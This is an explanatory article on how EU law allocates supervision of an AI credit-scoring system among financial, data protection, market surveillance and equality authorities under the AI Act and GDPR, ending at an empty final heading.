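# Which regulator leads when one AI system falls under several supervisors

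## How one AI system comes to answer to several authorities

An AI system often has more than one regulator, because supervision depends on the laws that apply to the system's use, and several laws can apply to one use. For example, a bank in an EU country might refuse someone a consumer loan because an AI system gave her a low score. Five authorities have an interest in that score: those responsible for the bank's solvency, the fair treatment of borrowers, personal data, AI systems and equal treatment. Each has its own statute, powers to demand documents and scale of fines. No EU law ranks the five. Rules in several statutes, together with agreements between the authorities, determine which of them leads and what the lead authority can do.

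### Five authorities and one refused loan

The prudential supervisor protects the bank's soundness and so, indirectly, its depositors' money. For the largest banks in the euro area, this is the European Central Bank; for most others, it is a national authority. It checks whether the score predicts default, since a model that approves too many bad borrowers produces losses. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, it can demand the model's documentation, the bank's own validation tests and the loan data, and it can send inspectors. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) adds technology risk to its remit, including the bank's dependence on an outside supplier of the model. It pays little attention to refused applicants, because a model that turns away good borrowers loses the bank some business but doesn't endanger the deposits.

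The loan applicant matters more to the conduct supervisor, which protects the bank's customers. The main law for this loan is the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which requires lenders to assess creditworthiness before they lend. If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention, an explanation she can understand and a review of the decision. The supervisor can ask to see the loan file and how the bank handles such requests. In some countries, the same body is both the prudential and the conduct supervisor.

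The data protection authority enforces the GDPR, the EU's law on personal data, against whoever decides why and how to process the data. That means the bank and any credit agency that supplied information or a score. The authority can demand whatever information it needs for its task and enter premises. It will ask which data went into the score, whether they were correct, and what the bank told the applicant about the logic behind it.

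The market surveillance authority enforces the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its name and many of its powers come from product safety law. It can inspect premises and demand technical documentation, data sets and, under stricter conditions, source code. It examines the system itself, including how the developers managed risks, what data they trained it on, and whether people can oversee it. For a bank's credit scoring, this authority is normally the financial supervisor acting in a second role. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a briefing by the Irish law firm William Fry, advises Irish firms to be ready to defend their classification of AI systems before the Central Bank of Ireland. The loan therefore involves five supervisory roles, but one authority may hold more than one of them.

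The last authority is the equality body, which acts against discrimination. EU law prohibits discrimination by racial or ethnic origin and by sex in access to services such as credit, and national laws often add other grounds. The equality body counts as a fundamental rights authority under the AI Act, so it is entitled to documents that the Act requires. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, routes the body's requests through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the bank or the supplier where necessary. The equality body keeps any power it has under national law to question the bank directly.

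| Authority | What it can order | Highest fine under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Prudential supervisor | More capital, limits on business, repairs to governance | 10% of annual net turnover |
| Conduct supervisor | National law decides | National law decides; in coordinated cross-border actions the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| Data protection authority | Changes to the processing, a halt to it, erasure of data | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
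| Market surveillance authority | Correction of the system, restriction, withdrawal from the market | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breach of the duties on high-risk systems |
| Equality body | An opinion or a binding decision, as national law provides; it can also go to court | No EU ceiling |

For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion, the percentages in the table come to roughly €1 billion for the prudential supervisor, €400 million for the data protection authority and €300 million for the market surveillance authority. An order to stop using its scoring system can hurt the bank more than a fine, because it must then find another way to decide on loans until it has a replacement.

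### Why credit scoring attracts so many of them

Duties under the AI Act depend on a firm's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional activity. A bank that builds its own scoring system is both, but if it licenses one, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples for the Act, treats a credit agency as the deployer of its scoring system even when a third party such as a bank uses the score to make a decision.

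The makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the base for other AI systems, have separate duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a system is built on someone else's model, the model and the system are regulated separately, and a different company may be responsible for each. Suppose the bank uses a large language model to read applicants' account statements before it scores them. The model's maker answers for the model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models, while the provider of the scoring system answers for that system.

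The Act's fullest set of duties applies to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because of what people use it for (Annex III). Point 5(b) of Annex III, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. According to Recital 58, these systems are high-risk because they determine people's access to money and to services like housing and electricity, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

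Within the same bank, some AI systems are high-risk and others are not. According to the European Commission, a score that supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage is high-risk. A system that only values collateral, or only monitors loans for internal prudential purposes after the bank has granted them, is not. William Fry, relying on the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, adds that a system used solely for pricing is not high-risk, but becomes so when it forms one integrated process with credit scoring. The authorities with an interest therefore vary from system to system. The market surveillance authority may have no high-risk duties to enforce for a monitoring tool that matters a good deal to the prudential supervisor.

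Credit scoring can also come close to social scoring, which the Act bans. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, places ordinary credit scoring outside the ban as long as it relies on relevant financial data and does not lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. A bank that fed in unrelated data about applicants' social lives would lose that protection.

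A German case strengthened the GDPR's application to credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

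Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is already such a decision when the score plays a determining role in whether a loan is granted. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument, in effect, that a score is only preparation for a decision, and read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The calculation was automated, and its effect was significant enough because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

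The court's reading of the words reflected a practical concern about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain how it arrived at the score, and the bank could not explain it either, because it generally does not know. After the judgment, the agency may produce such scores only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. The Wiesbaden court still had to assess whether German law contained a valid authorisation, according to the CJEU's accompanying press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

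Whether the SCHUFA judgment applies depends on how strongly the lender draws on the score. A bank whose staff actually weigh other evidence, and often depart from the score, can argue that they made the decision themselves. If a bank runs its own system and refuses online applications without human involvement, Article 22 applies even without the SCHUFA reasoning, because recital 71 of the GDPR gives that as an example.

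Two passages in the judgment widen the overlap further. The CJEU said that a national law authorising automated decisions must include safeguards against discriminatory effects, which brings data protection authorities into work that equality bodies also do. It also treated scoring as "profiling", the automated evaluation of personal aspects of someone's life. Under the AI Act, some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk class because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but Article 6(3) withholds this exemption from any system that profiles people. A system that produces credit scores will therefore be hard to exempt.

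### When the duties start

The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in Annex I products. If a bank refuses a loan in December 2026, the data protection authority, the financial supervisors and the equality body can act under their own laws, but the market surveillance authority cannot yet enforce the high-risk duties. The Act's bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

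IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that Isaca, a professional association of IT auditors, is pressing German lenders to test their credit scoring for bias now, because only a year remains and retraining a model takes months.

Under the amended Article 111, a system already in service before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council state in a recital that the date of the first unit of a given type and model is decisive. On that reading, a bank could license an older scoring product in 2028 and have none of the new duties, if the design had not changed. The article does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether routine retraining on newer loans would count. If it would, a lender that retrains its system to remove bias might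 bring it under the Act.

### Three ways the duties overlap

Two laws sometimes require much the same work. The GDPR requires a bank to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require deployers of credit scoring systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Both assessments cover who could be harmed and what the bank will do about it. The European Parliament and Council now allow the bank to refer to the relevant parts of the first assessment in the second, or to copy them in. This saves drafting, but two authorities can still read the same paragraph and disagree about whether it is good enough.

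Banks also deal with several authorities within their own sector. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency for bank regulation, is consulting until 31 January 2027 on guidelines to reduce duplicate data requests from supervisors and resolution authorities, which plan for bank failures.

In other cases the laws address the same subject, such as accuracy, but require different things. Under the GDPR, accuracy concerns the facts about one person, so if the bank's file contains a debt that the applicant has already paid, the bank must correct it. The AI Act covers the accuracy of the system and the quality of the data its developers used to train and test it. A prudential supervisor compares predicted defaults with actual ones across a whole portfolio. A model can predict badly even when the applicant's file is flawless, or do well on average while relying on a false entry about her.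 Work for one authority will therefore not satisfy another, and merging the paperwork would lose these distinctions. The EBA has compared banking law with the AI Act duty by duty to see where complying with one partly satisfies the other.

Obeying one law can also seem to mean breaking another. The usual example is data on protected groups. Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose (data minimisation), and Article 9 generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10 of the AI Act, however, requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and correct them. To find out whether a system rejects applicants of one ethnic origin more often than comparable applicants of another, a tester has to know, or at least estimate, who belongs to which group. Leaving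 ethnic origin out of the model doesn't remove the need for this test, because a postcode can stand in for it.

Data minimisation is a smaller obstacle to bias testing than Article 9 of the GDPR. Minimisation limits the data to what the purpose needs, and a test for ethnic bias needs data on ethnic origin. Article 9 covers only the categories it lists, which do not include sex or age. A bank can therefore check whether its system disadvantages women without special permission, though it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data.

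For the listed categories, the European Parliament and Council have provided a legal basis in a new Article 4a of the AI Act. It replaces a narrower provision and allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Six conditions apply:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job;
- technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security protect the data, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes);
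- only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it;
- no other party receives the data or can access them;
- the provider deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

Deployers may process the data under the same conditions, although Article 4a does not require them to test. The permission already applies, well before the related duty takes effect, so that providers can prepare lawfully.

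The conflict has mostly gone on paper, but the conditions still cause problems. If the bank licenses its system, the vendor has the duty to look for bias, but the fourth condition, read literally, stops the bank from passing on data about its applicants' ethnic origin. Deletion also means that an equality body investigating two years later may find the bank's account of its test but not the data needed to repeat it. Two authorities have reason to care about the words "strictly necessary", and a careful bank could satisfy one but not the other. A data protection authority will object if the bank used more sensitive data than the test needed, and a market surveillance authority will object if the test was too limited to find any bias.

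### Four meanings of "lead"

Such a bank would want to know which authority leads, and the answer depends on which of four jobs it has in mind.

The lead may be only the office that first receives a question or complaint. Each EU country has a single point of contact for the AI Act. If a market surveillance authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it sends its request through that contact point, which forwards it without deciding anything about the breach. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

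A coordinator of the file collects documents, shares them and keeps the other authorities informed, while each authority still decides under its own law. When the equality body asks for documents on the loan system, the amended Article 77 requires the market surveillance authority to obtain them and requires the two to assist each other. The market surveillance authority then does part of the coordinator's job, but it gains no say over whether the refusal was discriminatory.

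The European Parliament and Council made the AI Office the only authority that may pursue breaches of the AI Act involving certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Financial institutions' systems under financial supervision are an exception. Such exclusive power applies only under the law that grants it, so a data protection authority can still open a GDPR case about the same system.

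In the strongest sense, the lead regulator makes a decision that the others must accept. The Hesse commissioner lacked that power even within data protection law, because the CJEU confirmed that courts may fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. The CJEU's own reading of the GDPR binds national courts across the EU when the same issue comes up. The AI Act appoints no arbiter to settle disagreements between the authorities in the loan case. Article 77 preserves the equality body's powers and independence, so it could still conclude that the scoring system discriminates even if the market surveillance authority found nothing wrong with the system.

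## How the EU AI Act decides which authority is in charge

Under the AI Act, the responsible authority depends on who supplies or uses an AI system, what the system is for and, in some cases, whose model it runs on. Article 70 requires every EU country to designate at least one market surveillance authority. Article 74 assigns certain high-risk systems to particular kinds of authority, and Article 75 assigns some systems to the AI Office. The authority chosen under these rules leads only in enforcing the AI Act. Its findings don't bind data protection authorities or prudential supervisors, because those bodies apply other laws.

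### The rules in order

Article 74 lists its rules without ranking them, and Article 75 overrides several of them. The rules are easier to apply in the order below. The first one that fits usually determines which authority is in charge, although the provider and the deployer of one system can fall under different authorities.

1. If an EU institution, body or agency supplies or uses the system, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is in charge (Article 74(9)). The EDPS also oversees how those bodies handle personal data. The rule does not cover the Court of Justice when it acts as a court.
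2. The AI Office is in charge of the provider if the system is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The same holds, with four exceptions, if one company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose AI model beneath it (Article 75(1)).
3. If the system belongs to a product covered by Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device, a toy or a lift, the authority that already polices that product is in charge (Article 74(3)).
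4. If the system serves law enforcement, migration and border control, justice or democratic processes, the country must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence (Article 74(8)).
5. If a regulated financial institution supplies or uses the system in direct connection with financial services, the national financial supervisor is in charge (Article 74(6)).
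6. In all other cases, the country decides which market surveillance authority is responsible.

The rules on products, law enforcement and finance cover only high-risk systems. The AI Office's remit is not limited to these, so it also covers systems subject to lighter requirements, such as a chatbot whose users must be told they are talking to a machine.

Countries can depart from the product and finance rules "in appropriate circumstances", which Article 74 does not define, as long as they ensure coordination. A country could therefore have a general AI authority supervise banks' credit scoring. For law enforcement and justice, a country can choose which authority supervises but can't waive the independence conditions.

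Article 74 does not cover aircraft, cars and the other products in Section B of Annex I, which the sector's own authorities regulate mainly under the sector's own law. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery into that group in July. For products in Section A, existing enforcement procedures replace the AI Act's if they have the same objective and protect people equally well.

The AI Office's four exceptions apply only when the system and its model come from the same company or group. They return the following systems to national authorities:

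- systems related to any product in Annex I;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply;
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions is oddly drafted. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions. No police system could meet that condition, so it is most sensibly read as limiting the exception only for financial institutions.

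The boundary between the AI Office and the EDPS is also less firm than it could be. In January 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gave a joint opinion on the amendments. They wanted the operative provisions to set out this boundary, according to *Joint Opinion on the European Commission's Proposal* by AZOP, Croatia's data protection authority. The final Article 75 does not mention EU bodies. Only a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no rule of its own, excludes their systems from the AI Office's remit. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, itself an EU institution, the recital also keeps the Commission from supervising itself.

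### Seven systems

The table assumes that the country follows the standard allocation and that the bank and the insurer built their own systems, except where noted.

| System | Authority over the provider | Authority over the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring built by the bank | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
| Credit scoring bought from a non-financial vendor | Unclear: financial supervisor or another national authority | Financial supervisor |
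| Credit scoring bought from the developer of the general-purpose model beneath it | AI Office | Financial supervisor |
| Life insurance pricing | Insurance supervisor | Insurance supervisor |
| The bank's CV screening | Authority designated for employment systems | Authority designated for employment systems |
| The bank's fraud detection | Authority designated by default, with no high-risk duties to enforce | The same |
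| Assistant inside a very large online platform | AI Office | AI Office if the provider's group deploys it; otherwise a national authority |

The scoring system that the bank built from its own loan records is the simplest case. It doesn't run on a general-purpose model, it isn't part of a regulated product, and lending is plainly a financial service. Because the bank is both provider and deployer, one authority can examine how it designed the system and how its staff use it. Article 74(6) doesn't specify which supervisor is in charge in countries that have both a prudential and a conduct supervisor, so national law must determine this.

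The result is the same if the bank builds its scoring system on a model licensed from an AI company, because the model and the system then have different developers.

When the bank buys its scoring system from a vendor that is not a financial firm, the financial supervisor can examine the bank's use of it. Whether it can also pursue the vendor depends on a disputed reading of Article 74(6), discussed below.

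If an AI company develops a general-purpose model, builds a scoring system on it and sells that system to a bank, the AI Office supervises the company and the national financial supervisor supervises the bank. The exception to the AI Office's supervision in Article 75(1) covers only systems that financial institutions provide, so it doesn't apply to a system the bank merely uses. Article 75(1) extends the AI Office's power to deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider, and the bank meets neither condition. The bank's use of the system therefore falls under Article 74(6), which covers systems that financial institutions place on the market, put into service or use.

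Suppose this system rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group. The fault may lie in the developer's training data, which the AI Office oversees, or in the bank's input data and how its staff check the results, which the financial supervisor oversees. Neither authority can enforce the Act against both companies, and each may need the other's evidence to know which company is at fault.

Incident reports may also not reach the authority in the bank's country. The developer must report a serious incident to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Ireland and the bank is in Poland, the Irish authority receives the information. The Polish supervisor would depend mainly on the bank, which must also report serious incidents it identifies.

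Life insurance pricing goes to the insurance supervisor. According to *AI regulation in financial services*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance but does not list car or home insurance. An insurer can't take its pricing system out of the high-risk class by adding a fraud check. William Fry, again relying on the Commission's draft guidelines, points out that the fraud exclusion for credit scoring has no equivalent for life and health insurance. A fraud check would fall outside the class only if it were a separate system with its own purpose.

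The bank's CV screening is high-risk because it affects access to jobs, but recruiting staff is not a financial service. On the natural reading of "direct connection", the financial supervisor has no role under the AI Act, and the bank answers to the authority the country designated for employment systems. If the bank bought the tool from a company that also developed the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise that company. If the European Central Bank screened its own applicants the same way, the EDPS would be in charge because the central bank is an EU institution.

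The bank's fraud detection falls outside the high-risk class, so Article 74(6) does not apply. The country's default authority can enforce the Act's bans and any transparency duties, but it has little else to examine. The system becomes high-risk if the bank also uses the result to judge whether someone will repay a loan, because it is then scoring credit.

The AI Office supervises an assistant built into a very large online platform, regardless of who developed the model. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, reserves the "very large" status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If the platform company made the assistant, the AI Office supervises the company as both provider and deployer. If an outside firm supplied it, the AI Office supervises that firm, while a national authority supervises the platform company as deployer.

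The four exceptions don't apply to platforms. Read literally, Article 75(1) would therefore put the AI Office in charge of a bank's own scoring system, in place of the bank's financial supervisor, if a large marketplace integrated the system into its checkout. Whether this happened would depend largely on how closely the two services must be joined to count as "integrated".

Under the AI Act, scrutiny of platforms should start with the risk assessments, countermeasures and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards. However, the authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, even though the Commission has enforcement powers under both.

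### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office's new powers date from 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital laws. Until the high-risk duties begin, the AI Office can enforce the Act's bans and its transparency rules. Those rules include the duty to mark AI-generated content, which has applied to older systems since 2 December.

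The European Union amended Article 75 to give the AI Office all the powers of a national market surveillance authority, and added Articles 75a to 75d to regulate how the Office uses them. The Office can begin with a simple request for information, which a company may ignore, though it can be fined for a false answer. If the Office asks by formal decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer. The Office can order a company to give access to an AI system, explain it and preserve data. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms.

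The AI Office still needs national help to use force. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must assist and, where appropriate, call in the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review whether it is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites the legal scholar Michiel Luchtman for the point that the Commission can penalise a company for refusing to cooperate but can't physically coerce it.

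Before deciding on a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them, if the facts change materially, or if the company supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Without binding commitments, the AI Office can order changes and impose fines on the same scale as national authorities. If the company keeps refusing to comply, the AI Office can add a periodic penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day. For a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, the maximum would be €5 million a day.

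The AI Office must notify a country's market surveillance authority before restricting a system in that country's market or withdrawing it. The authority can't block the decision, but it might warn, for example, that banks in its country need time to replace a scoring system. The AI Office must also consult other authorities involved in applying the Act "where appropriate", and it decides when that is.

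National authorities can also ask the AI Office to act, under Article 75(2a). The procedure works as follows:

1. The national authority must have well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect a breach. Its request names the company, describes the facts and identifies the provisions at issue.
2. The country's single point of contact sends the request to the AI Office, which must take "utmost account" of it.
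3. Within four months, the AI Office must say that it intends to use its powers or give its reasons for not doing so.
4. If it proceeds, it must report major developments and the outcome to the contact point.

The four months cover only the decision whether to act. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, and a refusal does not return the case to the national authority. The EDPB and EDPS had warned in a joint opinion that exclusive competence could leave national authorities unable to act when the AI Office has not acted or does not intend to, according to *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados.

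The duty to give reasons makes it harder to stay silent but does not close that gap. If the AI Office refused to investigate the developer of the bank's scoring system, the financial supervisor could still examine how the bank uses it. That might protect this bank's applicants, but it would not correct the product for its other buyers.

Staffing will affect how often this happens. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140. That count covers all six of its units, including some that promote AI research rather than enforce the Act. Base pay for senior technical roles ran from $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. The amended Act promises the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the normal EU budget procedure. The staffing and pay figures predate the AI Office's new powers, so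 they show a difficult starting position but not how it has handled requests since August.

### Three gaps in the rule for banks

Article 74(6) makes practical sense because the financial supervisor already knows the bank, has inspectors and often employs people who can test a statistical model. The drawback is that a prudential supervisor has little concern for the applicants a bank refuses. The rule's wording also leaves three things unclear.

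One open question is what counts as a "direct connection" with a financial service, which Article 74 doesn't define. Lending decisions clearly have one and recruitment clearly doesn't, but other uses are harder to classify. A bank might use AI to monitor its loan officers' performance. That system is high-risk because it concerns employment, but its results could influence how the officers treat applicants. A bank's call centre might use software that infers customers' emotions from their voices while they discuss a loan. Emotion recognition is a separate high-risk category, but the bank is using it while providing a financial service, so the financial supervisor has the stronger claim.

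A broad reading of "direct connection" would give the bank fewer authorities to deal with, but it would also give employment questions to financial supervisors, who seldom handle them. The words "direct" and "provision of those financial services" better fit a narrower reading that covers dealings with customers but not the general running of the bank.

The Act also does not define "financial institution". In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), compiled by the Council's secretariat in March 2026, Ireland called for a separate definition and suggested a list of the relevant financial laws, similar to the list of product laws in Annex I. The final amendments define small and mid-sized companies but not financial institutions.

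The definition of "financial institution" in the Capital Requirements Regulation, which sets capital rules for banks, would not work for Article 74(6). It covers certain financial firms other than banks, so it would exclude the banks the article is meant for. Recital 158 of the AI Act is more useful because it mentions laws on banking, insurance, consumer credit and mortgages. It gives these only as examples, so it remains uncertain whether the article covers firms outside those laws.

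A credit agency such as SCHUFA calculates scores but does not lend, and the EU's regulation on credit rating agencies excludes consumer credit scores, so the agency probably falls outside Article 74(6). Yet its score can determine whether a bank grants a loan. A national authority with no financial role could then supervise the agency while the financial supervisor oversees the bank that relies on its score. A list like the one Ireland proposed would settle such cases, but it would have to be amended whenever the EU passed a new financial law.

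A related problem arises when a bank's technology subsidiary, which has no financial licence, develops both a general-purpose model and a scoring system. If the subsidiary isn't a financial institution, the exception from the AI Office's remit doesn't apply. The bank belongs to the same undertaking, so the AI Office would also supervise its use of the system. If the bank had developed both itself, the financial supervisor would have been responsible for the scoring system. Few banks develop such models, but it would be odd for the choice of supervisor to depend on a group's internal structure.

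It is still unclear who supervises the non-financial vendor that sells the bank its scoring system. On one reading, the financial supervisor oversees the whole system, vendor included, because Article 74(6) covers high-risk systems "used by financial institutions". One authority could then trace a fault from the bank's refusals back to the vendor's training data. The other reading relies on the words "in so far as", which seem to limit the supervisor to activity connected with financial services. On that reading, the supervisor would oversee the bank's use of the system but not the vendor, whose business is selling software.

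The second reading fits the wording better and avoids duplicate reviews. If the customer determined the authority, a vendor selling the same product to banks, telephone companies and landlords could have several authorities examining the same technical documentation. But if two authorities divided the system between them, the financial supervisor couldn't order the vendor to correct a fault and would have to persuade the other authority to do so. DORA partly addresses this by requiring banks' contracts with technology suppliers for critical functions to give supervisors rights of access and inspection. However, those rights are for controlling technology risk and don't let the supervisor enforce the AI Act against the vendor.

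### The European Central Bank receives information but doesn't enforce

The European Central Bank (ECB) knows the largest banks in the euro area best, but it can't enforce the AI Act for them because Article 74(6) refers to a national authority. National staff work alongside the ECB on these banks, so the national supervisor is familiar with them. Still, the case for using the existing supervisor is weakest for the largest banks.

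In an own-initiative opinion on the Digital Omnibus on AI, issued in March, the European Central Bank (2026) said it considers its mandate limited to prudential supervision. In its view, market surveillance authorities are responsible for checking that systems conform to the AI Act, identifying breaches and enforcing the rules. It also understands that it does not need to apply the Act in its own supervision.

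Under Article 74(7), national authorities that supervise banks and belong to the euro area's supervisory system should report to the ECB without delay anything that may interest it as prudential supervisor. For example, if a national authority found that a bank couldn't explain its scoring system, the ECB might want to know whether the bank's other models had the same problem.

The ECB objected that information mainly flows one way, from market surveillance authorities to the ECB. Its inspectors might learn something about a bank's AI systems that the market surveillance authority needs, but the Act gives them no explicit legal basis for sharing it. The ECB wanted a legal basis for sharing necessary information, subject to professional secrecy, and a similar arrangement between national authorities. It also wanted the reporting duty to cover market surveillance authorities that are not banking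 supervisors. In countries that depart from the standard allocation, a general AI authority currently has no duty under Article 74(7) to tell the ECB what it finds in a bank.

The European Parliament and Council amended Article 75 extensively but left Article 74 as it was, so Article 74 contains none of these changes. A general recital calls on authorities to avoid overlaps and inconsistent interpretations, but it does not provide the legal basis that the ECB considered necessary.

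Better communication would not resolve every conflict. Large banks often use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they need. According to a recital of the AI Act, these internal models are not high-risk, although credit scoring is. The two are closely linked because, under the Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank's internal models should play an essential role in approving credit.

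Suppose the market surveillance authority tells a bank to remove applicants' postcodes from its scoring system because they act as a proxy for ethnic origin. If the bank's internal model uses the same information, the bank may have to change that model too. Its estimates of default could then become less accurate, and the prudential supervisor might object. The ECB expects the two authorities to assess the models at different times in most cases, so the bank could finish one round of changes before it learns of the other authority's concerns. The ECB acknowledges that exchanging information would not remove this risk, because the requirements themselves conflict.

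The ECB also proposed reducing the overlap by excluding simple statistical techniques from the high-risk class. Logistic regression, long a common method of credit scoring, combines a limited number of factors with fixed weights. Anyone with access to the weights can see how each factor affects the result, and prudential supervisors already closely scrutinize banks' use of such models. The ECB therefore saw little benefit in applying the same duties to them as to complex, self-learning systems.

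This argument addresses the concern about opaque systems but not the one about discrimination. A regression can give a postcode a harmful weight and apply it to every applicant. Transparency makes the problem easier to find, but only if someone checks for it. The final amendments contain no exclusion for simple methods, so a bank can't assume that using one takes its scoring outside the high-risk rules.

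Before the Act was final, Clancy (2024) reported in *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks* a policy-maker's warning that the Commission's new role could conflict with the ECB's regulation of model risk. The exception for systems that financial institutions provide has since removed much of that danger. The ECB now describes a conflict mainly between itself and national market surveillance authorities.

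A paper summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2024) proposed integrating the oversight of digital innovation with prudential supervision, through collaboration between the ECB, the AI Office and the Act's board of national representatives. Present law allows closer collaboration, but making the ECB the enforcer is harder. The EU treaties let the Council give the ECB specific tasks only in prudential supervision, which has a different purpose from protecting applicants against discrimination. The treaties also exclude insurers from those tasks.

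### The GDPR applies whoever leads

None of these rules decides who enforces data protection law. Article 2(7) of the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, with narrow exceptions for testing for bias and for some data in regulatory sandboxes. The data protection authority can therefore open an investigation without permission from the AI Office or the financial supervisor, even after the AI Office has closed its own.

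Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, also told members of the European Parliament, as head of the EDPS, that data protection authorities keep all their investigative powers, including over systems that are not high-risk. For example, the bank's fraud detection is not high-risk, so the market surveillance authority has few duties to enforce there, but a customer whose account the bank has wrongly blocked can complain to the data protection authority about inaccurate data or an automated decision.

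The two roles remain separate even when one body holds both. The EDPS enforces the AI Act and data protection law for EU institutions, and Wiewiórowski said it had created a separate unit for its AI Act work. It was also considering new internal rules on cooperation between the two sides, because confidentiality and strict necessity limit what each may obtain from the other. National data protection authorities that supervise police or border systems under Article 74(8) face the same issue, since they cannot automatically use a file opened under the AI Act in a GDPR case.

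## How countries have divided the work among authorities

The AI Act specifies which kind of authority supervises some systems and leaves the rest to national law. A country can give most of the work to one AI authority, or spread it among existing sectoral authorities and make one of them the coordinator. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference site on the Act, contrasts Cyprus with Finland. Cyprus made its Commissioner of Communications the market surveillance authority, the single point of contact and the notifying authority, which approves certification bodies. Finland added AI to the work of several existing bodies, including its energy, transport and medicines authorities.

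With a single AI authority, a firm gets one interpretation of the Act for all its systems. A bank could settle how to classify its credit scoring, CV screening and chatbot with the same officials, and a vendor that sells to banks and landlords would have to justify its compliance only once. The country can also put its few AI specialists in one place. However, the financial supervisor keeps its powers under banking law, so the bank answers to two authorities. Both may examine the same scoring model, and the AI authority may know little about lending.

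The distributed model leaves lending with a supervisor that already knows the bank, but it splits oversight of the bank's AI systems among authorities. The financial supervisor examines the credit scoring and another authority examines the CV screening, even if the same team built both. If the two authorities interpret the rules on human oversight differently, the bank has to meet two standards or adopt the stricter one everywhere. A coordinator can reduce the risk of conflicting interpretations only if the other authorities follow its guidance.

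### What the counts measure

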